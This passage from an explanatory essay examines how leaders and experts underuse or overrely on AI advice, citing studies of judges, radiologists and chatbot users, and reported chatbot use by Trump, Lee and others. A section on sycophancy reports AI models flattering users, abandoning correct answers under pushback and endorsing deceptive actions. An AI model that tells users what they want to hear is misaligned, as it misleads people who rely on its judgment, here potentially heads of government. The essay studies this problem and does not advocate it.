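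The two sets of results are compatible. People in the earlier experiments who had seen no predictions also preferred the model or were about evenly split. People can also prefer machine advice to human advice while still giving it too little weight. Logg and colleagues told some participants that their advice came from an algorithm that drew on the guesses of 314 people, and others that it came from one randomly chosen person. An average of 314 guesses deserves almost all the weight unless the guessers share a bias. Participants gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34 and the single person's advice a weight of 0.24.

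*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies with 82,078 participants, offers a broader explanation. People had a modest preference for AI, of 0.27 standard deviations, when they thought it was more capable than a human and the case did not seem to need personal treatment. When either condition was missing, they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations. The preference for AI was stronger in what people said than in what they did. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) points out that people's reliance also depends on how expert the researchers make the human and the algorithm sound, so differences in wording explain some of the remaining conflict between studies.

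A leader may think that a foreign crisis meets neither condition. She may doubt that a machine understands her adversary better than she does, and she will probably think the crisis is unlike the past cases an AI has learned from.

### Judges who override risk scores

Many American courts use a statistical tool to score the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again before trial. The tool adds up points for factors such as age, past convictions and pending charges, and recommends release or detention. The judge can ignore the recommendation.

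In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied about 60 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 18 percent of an algorithm's recommendations to release or detain defendants. They detained about 12 percent of the defendants it recommended releasing, and released more than half of those it recommended detaining.

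A judge who releases more people than the tool recommends may be more lenient without being worse at predicting, so the researchers compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 of every 100 defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the court had released the 80 with the lowest risk scores. Nobody can observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the researchers could use defendants released by lenient judges to estimate how similar defendants detained by strict judges would have behaved.

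The judges' overrides of the tool raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the tool, and nearly 70 percent did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The remaining 10 percent of judges beat the tool. To find out why, the researchers built another algorithm that predicted the judges' decisions from the information available to the tool. The better judges made better decisions than the predicted ones, which suggests they also used relevant information the tool lacked. The weaker judges made worse decisions than the predicted ones, so what they added was mostly noise. They gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else on pretrial release had been arrested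 for a serious violent offence. In a survey, the better judges put more emphasis on mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker ones put more on demographic factors such as race.

The two groups had similar years of experience and similar politics, although the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. This is discouraging for a leader who expects to know from experience when to overrule an AI. She might be one of the exceptions, but she would need a record of her past overrides to know.

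The objection that judges care about more than prediction is fairly weak here, because the law tells these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct before trial, and the results were similar for different kinds of misconduct and different groups of defendants. The objection is stronger for sentencing. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that Virginia judges who had risk scores still tended to be lenient with young defendants, even though youth strongly predicts reoffending. Those judges may have accepted the prediction but thought young people deserved mercy.

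A risk score's influence can also fade. Kentucky required its courts to use risk assessments from 2011, and Stevenson found that a small initial rise in releases wore off as judges returned to their old habits. By the start of 2016, more than half of the effect had disappeared, according to The Intercept (2020). Courts faced no penalty for ignoring the scores.

Judges within the same system also differ widely in how often they follow machine advice. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) found that 15 percent of judges followed recommendations to release less than 40 percent of the time, while 22 percent followed them more than 70 percent of the time. The judges who followed the tool most often released over three times as many defendants as those who followed it least, with no difference in reoffending.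 A judge's age, district and previous occupation helped predict how often they followed the tool, but the factors the researchers could observe left half of the variation unexplained.

*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that risk tools have so far changed judges' decisions about bail and sentences only modestly, if at all. Whether that is a loss depends on how good the tool is. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael 2024) reports a randomised trial in which risk recommendations did not make a judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate. The tool alone generally did worse than the judge, so it was reasonable to give it little weight.

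### Radiologists and doctors

In radiology, different goals are less likely to explain why experts ignore AI, because the question is whether a scan shows a disease. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that professional radiologists performed better on average when given contextual information about the patient, which the AI did not have, but not when given the AI's predictions.

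The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and wrongly treated them as independent of what they had seen themselves. In an invented example, one in ten patients has pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow on the scan that triples the odds, and the AI's result from the same scan would quadruple them on its own. If the two were independent evidence, she could multiply the odds by both and get 12 to 9, or a probability of 57 percent. But if the AI's result already reflects the shadow and everything else she noticed, the correct odds are 4 to 9, or 31 percent.

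A doctor who makes both mistakes will tend to change her mind too little when the AI disagrees with her and can become too confident when it agrees. A president could do the same, since her AI and her staff may have read many of the same reports.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, hospitals should usually give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help. A government could divide visa applications or tax audits this way, but it would find it much harder to hand whole decisions about war to an AI.

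Doctors have also underused language models. In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 American doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Those who could consult GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those with only the usual reference materials scored 74 percent. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Some of that gap may reflect skill at writing prompts, because the researchers had written a careful prompt for GPT-4 and the doctors had to write their own.

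In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that people with AI help did better on average than people without it, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. When the AI was more accurate than the person, the two together were usually less accurate than the AI alone. A leader who keeps the final say over a superior AI will therefore probably lose some of its advantage.

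### Automation bias and selective adherence

Officials can also trust a machine too much. In March 2003, the software of an American Patriot missile battery near the Iraqi border classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The operators had only seconds to decide, and the battery shot down the jet, killing both of its crew. Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov made the opposite choice in 1983, when a satellite system reported five American missiles. He correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles, which gave him a reason from outside the system to doubt it.

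Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) looked for automation bias in more ordinary public decisions. In experiments in the Netherlands, participants chose which teacher's contract a school should not renew. They saw a prediction of each teacher's performance and other evidence that should have made them doubt it. Some participants thought the predictions came from an algorithm, others from a human expert. The 605 citizens in the first experiment were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

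The second experiment, with 904 citizens, also tested selective adherence, meaning a greater readiness to follow advice that matched a stereotype. Participants were more likely to act on an unfavorable prediction about a teacher when the teacher belonged to an ethnic minority. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from a person or a machine. This supports the view that people will follow AI advice as selectively as they follow human advice, though the participants were not officials.

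The third experiment involved 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. The authority's risk model had treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment can't rule out that Dutch civil servants were always more careful than the public.

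Judges have shown something similar to selective adherence in real cases. The Intercept describes 2019 research that found Kentucky judges were more likely to override a "moderate" risk score and set cash bail when the defendant was Black. The judges apparently interpreted the same score to fit the view they already leaned towards, treating it as reassuring for white defendants and as a warning for Black defendants. But the researchers could not see everything the judges knew about each defendant, so the controlled experiments are clearer evidence of selective adherence.

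Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) studied this question in a national security setting. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, offered them advice from a human analyst or an AI, and let them change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias was strongest among people who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew the most. Whether people switched also depended on the difficulty of the task, their confidence in themselves, and whether the advisor was described as thoroughly tested.

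If this pattern holds for leaders, they may be most likely to over-rely on AI soon after they start using it, when they know enough to find it impressive but have seldom seen it fail. However, the participants were members of the public, and no lives depended on whether they identified planes correctly.

### Language models that give wrong answers

Shaw and Nave, at the Wharton School, use "cognitive surrender" to mean accepting an AI's answer in place of one's own reasoning, without checking it. Their three experiments, published in January 2026, had more than 1,300 participants and nearly 10,000 trials, according to Wharton Executive Education (2026).

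Participants solved seven puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In a typical puzzle of this kind, a pen and a notebook cost $11 together, and the notebook costs $10 more than the pen. Many people answer that the pen costs $1, but it costs 50 cents. Some participants could consult a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation either way.

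In the first experiment, with 359 people, participants consulted the chatbot on about half of the puzzles. Those who consulted it followed its correct answers 93 percent of the time and its wrong answers 80 percent. People without the chatbot solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0 percent when it was right and 31.5 percent when it was wrong. Access also raised average confidence from 65 to 77 percent, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

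Relying on the chatbot still paid off on average. Participants with access solved about 51 percent of the puzzles overall, which was better than working alone even though the researchers had sabotaged half of its answers. If people used an AI in the same way whatever its accuracy, access would raise their average score as long as it was right more than about 36 percent of the time:

(0.36 × 71.0) + (0.64 × 31.5) ≈ 45.7

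If the AI were 95 percent accurate, their average score would be about 69 percent. The harm would come from the few cases in which the AI was wrong, and people might not notice them. In the third experiment, participants were about as confident after wrong AI answers as after right ones. A leader can accept this if the errors concern small matters and she can reverse them, but one undetected error about an enemy's intentions could outweigh many small gains.

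*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes another drawback. Participants could decline to answer, and the researchers paid them for accuracy. Access to AI advice made them less willing to say they didn't know, even though the advice was usually wrong. The researchers argue that relying on the tool can't have been sensible delegation, because it was unreliable. But it could have been sensible if participants didn't know how unreliable the tool was and were used to getting good answers from chatbots. Either way, the effect matters in government, where admitting ignorance can lead a president to wait a day or ask for more intelligence before acting.

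In an experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues with 991 participants, people who used assistants built on GPT-4 Turbo forecast about a quarter more accurately than those who used a weaker model that gave no forecasts. One of the assistants helped even though the researchers had instructed it to be overconfident and neglect base rates.

All these models are old by the standards of late 2026. Newer ones make fewer mistakes, which strengthens the case for relying on them but gives users less practice at noticing errors. The puzzle experiments also used laboratory volunteers and people recruited online. They stood to gain at most 20 cents and a lottery entry from a correct answer, and they had no reason to hope for one answer over another. A leader asking about a war she has promised to win has far more at stake and a strong reason to hope for a particular answer.

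### What leads to too little or too much reliance

**Expertise** usually reduces reliance on advice. The security professionals, radiologists and physicians all made too little use of good advice, while the puzzle-solvers followed bad advice too readily. Experts may have private information that justifies overriding the advice. The best judges did, but most judges overestimated the value of theirs. General ability seems to help people reject bad advice. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants who scored higher on a reasoning test were less likely to follow wrong answers, and those who trusted AI more were more likely to follow them.

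People say they prefer a human decision-maker when the stakes are high. In *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025) asked nationally representative samples in six countries about ten decisions, most involving serious risks, and a strong majority preferred a human. AMA's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis which found that people preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, but found no significant difference when they only evaluated it. The preference for humans was weaker when the decision felt remote or had little personal relevance. A president might therefore admire an AI's analysis of another country's war but want a general's opinion about her own.

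Accountability can make people more or less likely to follow machine advice, depending on what they expect others to blame them for. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) models workers who know that following or overriding an algorithm reveals something about their ability. The less skilled workers would do best to follow it, but they sometimes override it to avoid looking unskilled. An analyst who fears replacement by an AI has the same incentive, and so might a leader who won office by claiming superior judgment.

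A machine's recommendation can also protect the person who follows it from blame. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail decisions that judges made with and without an algorithm's recommendation. A recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. Albright attributes this to judges facing less blame for a mistake, because they could point to the recommendation if a released defendant committed a crime. Such judges may change their decisions without changing their estimates of the risk, so part of what looks like deference may be an attempt to avoid blame.

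Seeing the model make errors led people to abandon it in the 2015 experiments, but feedback helped Shaw and Nave's participants use AI more selectively. Those who were paid for correct answers and told immediately whether each one was right rejected 42 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 percent in the control group. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often. The results probably differ because Shaw and Nave's participants saw each of the chatbot's answers before deciding whether to use it, and could check it by working through the puzzle. The earlier participants had to choose between their own predictions and the model's before seeing the ones that would determine their pay. A leader would see an AI's estimate of a foreign government's plans before deciding, but she couldn't check it by arithmetic.

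Giving people a little control over an algorithm's output can reduce their aversion to using it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people were willing to use imperfect algorithms if they could modify them even slightly. A review by Burton and colleagues, summarised in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), lists lack of control among five main causes of aversion, along with false expectations and weak incentives. An AI that lets a leader adjust its estimate might therefore have more influence than one that doesn't, even if her adjustments make the estimate somewhat worse.

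Time pressure had little effect on how much Shaw and Nave's participants relied on AI. Without AI, they solved 33 percent of the puzzles when they had 30 seconds for each, and 47 percent when they had unlimited time. But participants with the time limit consulted the chatbot no more often than those without it, and they followed its wrong answers about as often, 72 percent of the time compared with 75. Hurried people had more to gain from a good AI because their own answers were worse. The Patriot operators had even less time and no easy way to check, so pressure may have a larger effect in combat than it did in the puzzles.

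Fluent explanations probably increase reliance, but Shaw and Nave couldn't measure by how much because their chatbot explained both its right and wrong answers. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) tested the effect more directly and found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether or not it was correct. An explanation helps a leader who can find the flaw in it, but one who can't will be persuaded as easily by a merely plausible explanation as by a good one.

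**Agreement with what someone already believes** may matter most for political leaders, yet many reliance experiments leave it out. They use tasks such as solving puzzles or checking scans for pneumonia, where few people have a preferred answer. The Dutch citizens who followed stereotyped advice and the Danish councillors who misread tables about public services did have prior leanings. A president could plausibly rely too much and too little on the same AI, accepting a mistaken summary of a trade dispute she has never thought about and dismissing a sound forecast about a war she campaigned on.

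## How do political leaders use AI chatbots for advice today?

Several national leaders already consult AI chatbots. Outsiders know little about what they ask, especially in the case with the highest stakes, because the conversations are private and leaders can choose to discuss only the harmless ones.

### Trump, Grok and Venezuela

In December 2025, Elon Musk met Donald Trump in the Oval Office, a meeting the White House did not disclose. Trump spent hours asking Musk's chatbot, Grok, about his presidency and legacy, according to an October 2026 TIME report quoted at length in *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026). American forces were striking boats that Trump said were smuggling drugs from Venezuela, and he asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok answered that Maduro was repressive and deeply unpopular and that many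 Venezuelans would probably celebrate. After US forces seized Maduro the following month and people celebrated in the streets, Trump concluded that Grok was "ingenious".

TIME's account of the exchange comes from one unnamed official who was present, and the word "ingenious" comes from unnamed officials. Other outlets, including Euronews in *Did Trump order Maduro’s kidnapping based on Grok’s advice?* (2026), repeated the story but relied on TIME, so they don't independently confirm it.

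Even if every detail is right, the story doesn't show that Grok's answer changed Trump's decision, so the headline of Zhang (2026), *Trump Used Grok to Help Talk Him Into Illegal Invasion of Venezuela*, goes further than the evidence allows. Zhang notes that the boat strikes were already under way and that the United States began seizing Venezuelan oil tankers that same month. Trump had also confirmed in October 2025 that he had authorised CIA operations inside Venezuela. He probably already believed what Grok told him, in which case he was agreeing with it rather than deferring to it. To know more, we would need to know what he would have done if Grok had predicted riots against the Americans.

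The question was also easy. Maduro's unpopularity was well known, and "many" Venezuelans could be celebrating even if many others were not. If a first-rate advisor had a 95 percent chance of getting this right and a poor one had an 85 percent chance, Grok's success would raise the odds that it is first-rate by only about 12 percent (95 ÷ 85 ≈ 1.12). A leader who called it ingenious on this evidence would be giving it far too much credit, and might then trust it on a harder question.

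The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2026 that officials had presented Trump with a classified CIA assessment of who could keep order in Venezuela if Maduro fell. The CIA judged that senior members of Maduro's government, including Vice President Delcy Rodríguez, were best placed to do so. After the raid, Trump worked with Rodríguez instead of installing the opposition. His choice fits the CIA's assessment, though he may have had other reasons. The report did not cover how ordinary Venezuelans would react, so we can't tell from it whether Grok and the analysts disagreed about that.

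### The demand for records

On 28 October two senior Democratic congressmen, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, wrote to Trump about the TIME report. Their letter (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, 2026) argues that anything he or his staff typed into a chatbot for official purposes, and the answers they received, belong to the United States. A federal law on presidential records requires the White House to keep such material. The letter covers ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity as well as Grok.

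Raskin and Garcia were concerned that chatbots make mistakes, that private conversations about military plans could leak, and that a chatbot's owner can shape its answers. On the risk to security, they mentioned Musk's business interests in China, an ally of Maduro. They asked for a briefing by 11 November on the handling of classified information and any access by outside companies, according to The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026). The White House did not immediately comment, but an official told Politico that the administration preserves all the records the law requires. That reply leaves open whether the administration thinks the law covers these conversations, since it might argue that a president's questions about his own legacy are personal.

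The letter is partisan, and *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report* (Cortellessa, 2026) presents it as a preview of the scrutiny Trump would face from a Democratic House. The chat records would be valuable to historians whatever the motive for demanding them. People often reveal their opinion in how they phrase a question, so a saved prompt can show what a leader believed just before getting advice, which ordinary briefings seldom record.

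### Leaders who describe their own use

In October 2026, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, published an answer from Google's Gemini that supported his position in a dispute over whether the heads of investigative agencies should attend cabinet meetings. Opposition politicians objected to his relying on a chatbot for constitutional questions. His office said he had used it to verify legal facts, not to make government decisions (Han, 2026, *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*).

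Na Kyung-won, an opposition legislator, then asked Gemini about the same dispute and received a warning that Lee's argument could threaten the agencies' political neutrality. She accused him of framing his question to get the answer he wanted. He may have, but Han also cites two researchers, Danaé Metaxa and Alex Engler, who note that chatbots can give different answers to identical questions. Lee and Na could have settled this by publishing their exact wording and running each version twenty times. Whatever the cause, Lee had a position before he published the answer, and he used the answer for political cover, much as other leaders have used intelligence estimates.

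Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens industri in August 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat for a second opinion. He wanted to know what others had done and whether his government should think the complete opposite. Critics replied that Swedes had not voted for ChatGPT, and his spokesman said Kristersson did not enter sensitive information. If Kristersson described his habit accurately, he used chatbots to look for objections, which few leaders in the historical cases did.

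The best-documented case is that of Peter Kyle, who was the British technology secretary when the magazine New Scientist obtained his ChatGPT records through a freedom of information request in March 2025. Kyle had asked why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on, and what terms such as "antimatter" and "quantum" meant.

American legislators have described similar uses. Senator Tommy Tuberville says he consults ChatGPT on long drives to learn about Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes. Trump told reporters in September 2026, "I use AI. Yes, I do," but would not say how.

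| Leader | Reported use | Evidence of the use | Evidence that it changed a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | Venezuelans' reaction to Maduro's capture | One unnamed official who was present | None |
| Lee Jae Myung | A legal question in a political dispute | His own publication of the answer | None; his office denies it |
| Ulf Kristersson | Second opinions and opposing views | His own account in an interview | None |
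| Peter Kyle | Explanations, policy background and publicity | Government records | None |
| Tommy Tuberville | Background on health programmes | His own account in an interview | None |

The empty last column is weak evidence that chatbots have no influence. Leaders have little reason to admit that a chatbot changed their mind, and voters might punish a leader who did.

### Advice that arrives through staff

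Leaders can also receive a chatbot's advice without knowing it. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* contrasts Diella, Albania's much-publicised "AI minister" for public procurement, with officials who quietly ask a chatbot to summarise a policy or suggest proposals. The summary determines which parts of the policy the official sees. Such use came to light by accident in the office of Anna Paulina Luna, an American congresswoman, when a summary of an amendment to a defence bill went out with text from Claude still in it. Luna defended her staff's use of AI.

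CNN reported a more dangerous case in September 2026. An intelligence report had claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. As the US military prepared to intercept the ship, officials discovered that the report's author had relied on a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. A commander reading the report would have taken its conclusion for a human analyst's judgment.

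*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, suggests how easily this influence could pass unnoticed. In their experiment, 50 specialists in cause and effect analysed data with an AI agent and recommended whether to continue a policy. The analysis involved four choices, each between two defensible options. For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. The specialists chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

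The agent also favoured one of the two final recommendations, again chosen at random. This had a much smaller effect of 17 percentage points, which was not statistically clear. But the agent's leanings on the earlier choices correctly predicted 82 percent of the recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common one. The agent seems to have influenced the specialists' conclusions mainly through those earlier choices. More than half of the specialists rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent when they explained their choices.

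Both options were reasonable, so following the agent was not a mistake, and the specialists had no political stake in the answer. The risk for a government is that many analysts use the same model, so a president who consulted five analysts might hear only one opinion about how to read the evidence.

### Sycophancy

The Chinese ship was a plain error, but Keren Yarhi-Milo fears a problem that is harder to spot. Her historical work showed how much leaders trust their own theories about an adversary, and in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* (2026) she warns that AI may amplify leaders' biases by "handing them back their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis". The main reason to expect this is sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear.

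Sycophancy comes partly from how companies train their models. People compare answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Most people like agreement, so the model learns to agree, much as human yes-men do. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users too much. The company later said that giving more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened other safeguards.

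How often models give way when challenged depends on what one measures. In a 2025 test called SycEval, researchers challenged the answers that three leading models gave to mathematical and medical questions. The models gave way in 58 percent of cases, moving from a wrong answer to a right one in 44 percent and from right to wrong in 15 percent (the figures are rounded). A good advisor also changes her mind when corrected, so the moves from right to wrong are the worrying ones, since a president who pushed back on a correct estimate would sometimes get a wrong one in return.

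In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on personal matters, where there is often no right answer to check. The models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving someone. The researchers then ran experiments with 1,604 people on conflicts in their personal lives. Flattering answers left participants more convinced they had been right and less willing to make amends. Participants also rated those answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

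In 2025, Steve Rathje and colleagues studied a situation closer to a leader's. In three experiments, 3,285 people discussed political issues with chatbots that either agreed or disagreed with them. Agreeable chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones did the reverse. Participants thought the agreeable chatbot was unbiased and the disagreeable one was highly biased. When the researchers tested validation and one-sided facts separately, they found that validation made the conversations more enjoyable, but the one-sided facts made people more certain. A leader who told her chatbot to stop complimenting her might therefore remove the visible flattery but still be misled by its choice of facts.

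A user's wording matters too. Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that models were much more sycophantic when users made statements than when they asked questions, and that sycophancy increased as users sounded more certain. Power tends to make people more confident in their first answers, so leaders may be especially likely to get sycophantic replies. A leader who wants to avoid this can simply ask a question. "How long can the city hold?" should get a more honest answer than "I'm sure the city can hold for 70 days".

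Companies can reduce sycophancy. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies less than 6 percent of the time on prompts designed to provoke them, compared with 14.5 percent for its predecessor. Most of the models in these studies are more than a year old, and their successors may flatter less. None of the studies involved heads of government. A famous leader poses an extra difficulty, because a model has probably been trained on her speeches and could infer what she wants to hear even from a neutral question.

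### Asking until the answer fits

A leader can get a welcome answer even if a chatbot never flatters her. She can ask again, reword the question or switch to another model until she likes the result. Leaders have always shopped for advice, but nobody notices when a president switches chatbots, while shopping among human advisors takes time and is harder to hide. An analyst remembers giving an unwelcome answer and may tell a colleague or a journalist. Replacing an advisor can also attract attention, as it did when newspapers reported that Tulsi Gabbard had dismissed the head of the National Intelligence Council.

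An invented example shows how much this can distort a leader's judgment. A president thinks a plan has a 50 percent chance of being sound. A chatbot endorses 80 percent of sound plans and 30 percent of unsound ones, and its answers to repeated questions are independent. If she asks once and it endorses the plan, she should raise her estimate to 73 percent:

0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.3) ≈ 0.73

Now suppose the president will ask up to five times and stop at the first endorsement. She will almost certainly get one if the plan is sound, but she also has an 83 percent chance of getting one if it isn't (1 − 0.7⁵). Someone who knew only that she had found an endorsement this way should put the chance that the plan is sound at 55 percent. If the endorsement came after four rejections and she counted all five answers, she should put the chance at only 2 percent, but if she forgets the rejections, she will still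 feel 73 percent sure.

A single model's answers are not independent, because it draws on the same knowledge each time. A well-informed model might reject a bad plan five times in a row. Rewording the question or switching models helps a leader get a different answer. CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* compared eight models on foreign policy choices. Some, including Gemini 1.5 and a small version of Llama, tended to choose escalation, while Claude, GPT and a larger Llama chose to reduce the conflict. These are old models, and newer ones may differ less, but a leader who wanted hawkish advice could have found it by trying a few of them.

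The same habit can also protect against error. In *Can a president consult an AI oracle?* (Bryson 2026), Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who studies the governance of AI, says that when an answer isn't immediately evident she tries several independent models, preferably from different countries, just as she would ask several people about a hard problem. Whether the habit protects a leader depends on whether they keep the answers they dislike. Readers could tell that from a log of every prompt, but not from a single published answer like Lee's.

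### Opaque intelligence and accountable leaders

Leaders may turn to chatbots for better reasons than flattery. Rebecca Hersman, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued at a conference in April 2026 that many leaders have distrusted intelligence agencies since the failure over Iraq's weapons. The agencies also hide their sources and methods, and leaders frustrated by this may turn to their own language models as trusted advisors, according to NSDPI's *Expert Panel Scrutinizes the Tradecraft Implications of AI* (2026). A chatbot will answer follow-up questions at any hour and offer reasons for any answer it gives.

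The reasons a chatbot gives may not be the real ones. Amy McAuliffe of the University of Notre Dame told the same conference that no AI can yet properly explain its own decisions. Bryson similarly points out that a chatbot may cite a document that played no part in producing its answer. A reader can still check whether the document supports the claim, but a president usually can't check a secret informant in the same way. Hersman's other worry is harder to address. Models are so strongly geared toward being helpful that they tend not to acknowledge gaps in their knowledge, whereas the intelligence agencies learned after Iraq to state how confident they are and what evidence they lack. A leader who relied on a chatbot instead of her analysts could get a fluent guess on a question the analysts would have said they couldn't answer.

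Bryson doubts that the tool is the main problem. A journalist asked her how one could tell whether a president was still in control or merely endorsing a machine's conclusion. She answered that the question applies to anyone, and that the more powerful the person, the more they need to be "immersed in a network that holds that power to account". She sees no simple way to monitor whether the tool is used well, but she thinks leaders should say where their knowledge comes from so that others can check it.

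By that standard Lee did better than Trump, despite drawing more public criticism. He disclosed the answer, Na tested it within days, and voters learned that Gemini could support either side. Nobody could test Grok's answer about Venezuela until ten months after the conversation, long after the operation had ended. Bryson's argument is less convincing for decisions that have to stay secret. Parliaments and newspapers can't check a president's prompts the night before a raid, so accountability would depend on the few people in the room and on records that someone reads later.

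### Chatbots that disagree

A chatbot also has a clear advantage over a human advisor because it has no career to protect. It can tell a president that her war will fail, and she can still consult it afterward. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out in 2024 that AI could challenge leaders' assumptions but could also make groupthink worse. A chatbot could also give its analysis directly to the leader. In 1964 Lyndon Johnson's officials left the analysts' doubts about bombing out of their final report, but a president with a chatbot could have asked for the objections himself.

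After the war with Iran had begun, Alex de Waal, a professor at Tufts University, asked Claude to write a memo to the president on joining Israel in an attack, using only public material from before the war. He describes the exercise in *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?*, published by the World Peace Foundation. Claude took about four minutes. The memo put the chance of a rapid political collapse in Iran at 10 to 15 percent, a long regional war at 40 to 50 percent, and a stalemate that strengthened the hardliners at 35 to 45 percent. It warned of severe and partly irreversible costs.

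The memo shows that a chatbot will produce arguments against a president's policy, but it is poor evidence that a chatbot can predict events. Although De Waal checked that the sources were dated before the war, later knowledge could still have shaped his prompt, which specified an opening strike on the supreme leader and asked for the risks. A president who asked for the benefits might have received a more favorable memo. The National Intelligence Council had reached a similar conclusion about regime change before the war, so Trump already had access to an unwelcome estimate.

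Better evidence comes from a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. More than 2,000 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had instructed to argue against the theory. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. So a chatbot can change firmly held opinions when someone sets it up to disagree. But the participants had not staked their careers on those opinions, and they did not choose the chatbot's instructions.

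Chatbots also don't automatically share a leader's politics. In June 2026 the Washington Post found that every chatbot it tested leaned left, even Grok, according to *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* (Schorr, 2026). A conservative president who asks a neutral question may therefore get some resistance. But testing a model's default answers can't show how it responds to a user who has made his views clear.

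A chatbot's owner can retrain it to change its answers, even though it can't fear dismissal as a human advisor can. Musk has changed Grok to stop it giving answers he considered politically correct, and in July 2025, after one such change, it praised Hitler. Unless a government has its own system, such as the model built for the presidency that Lawfare has discussed, a leader's chatbot belongs to a company that wants her to keep using it and may want other things from her. In Rathje's experiments, people thought the chatbot that disagreed with them was the biased one, so a leader who switches from a chatbot that disagrees with her to a more agreeable one may believe she has found a more objective advisor.

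## Will leaders defer to AI advisors that clearly outperform them?

Suppose the tests eventually show beyond doubt that an AI estimates better than a president and her analysts on most of the questions she faces. No leader has had such an advisor yet, so predictions about whether she would defer to it have to start from how leaders treat human advisors. A better advisor would change some of the seven conditions that seem to favour deference and leave others much the same.

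### The seven conditions with a better advisor

1. No prior commitment: little direct change. A better estimate can't release a president from a promise she has already made, though it might reach her before she makes it. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander describes asking a system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. The answer, 7 percent, took five minutes and cost $8. Lyndon Johnson's administration asked its analysts about the domino thesis only weeks after making it policy. An administration with an AI could ask during the meeting, if it wanted to know.

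2. Specific and actionable content: some improvement. The FutureSearch system explained its forecast, partly by pointing to the more than 200 viruses that cause colds, and offered to estimate the chance of a smaller reduction. But the warning before Midway was specific because codebreakers had read Japanese messages. Without those messages, better reasoning could not have produced it.

3. A visible record: the largest improvement. An AI can answer thousands of questions that someone later scores, while most intelligence agencies don't score their analysts at all. Alexander adds that an AI is a standard product with a name. Many people trust the election forecaster Nate Silver, but he can't answer everyone's questions, and a well-known AI could. A visible record also includes visible mistakes, which have led people to abandon a model that was better than they were.

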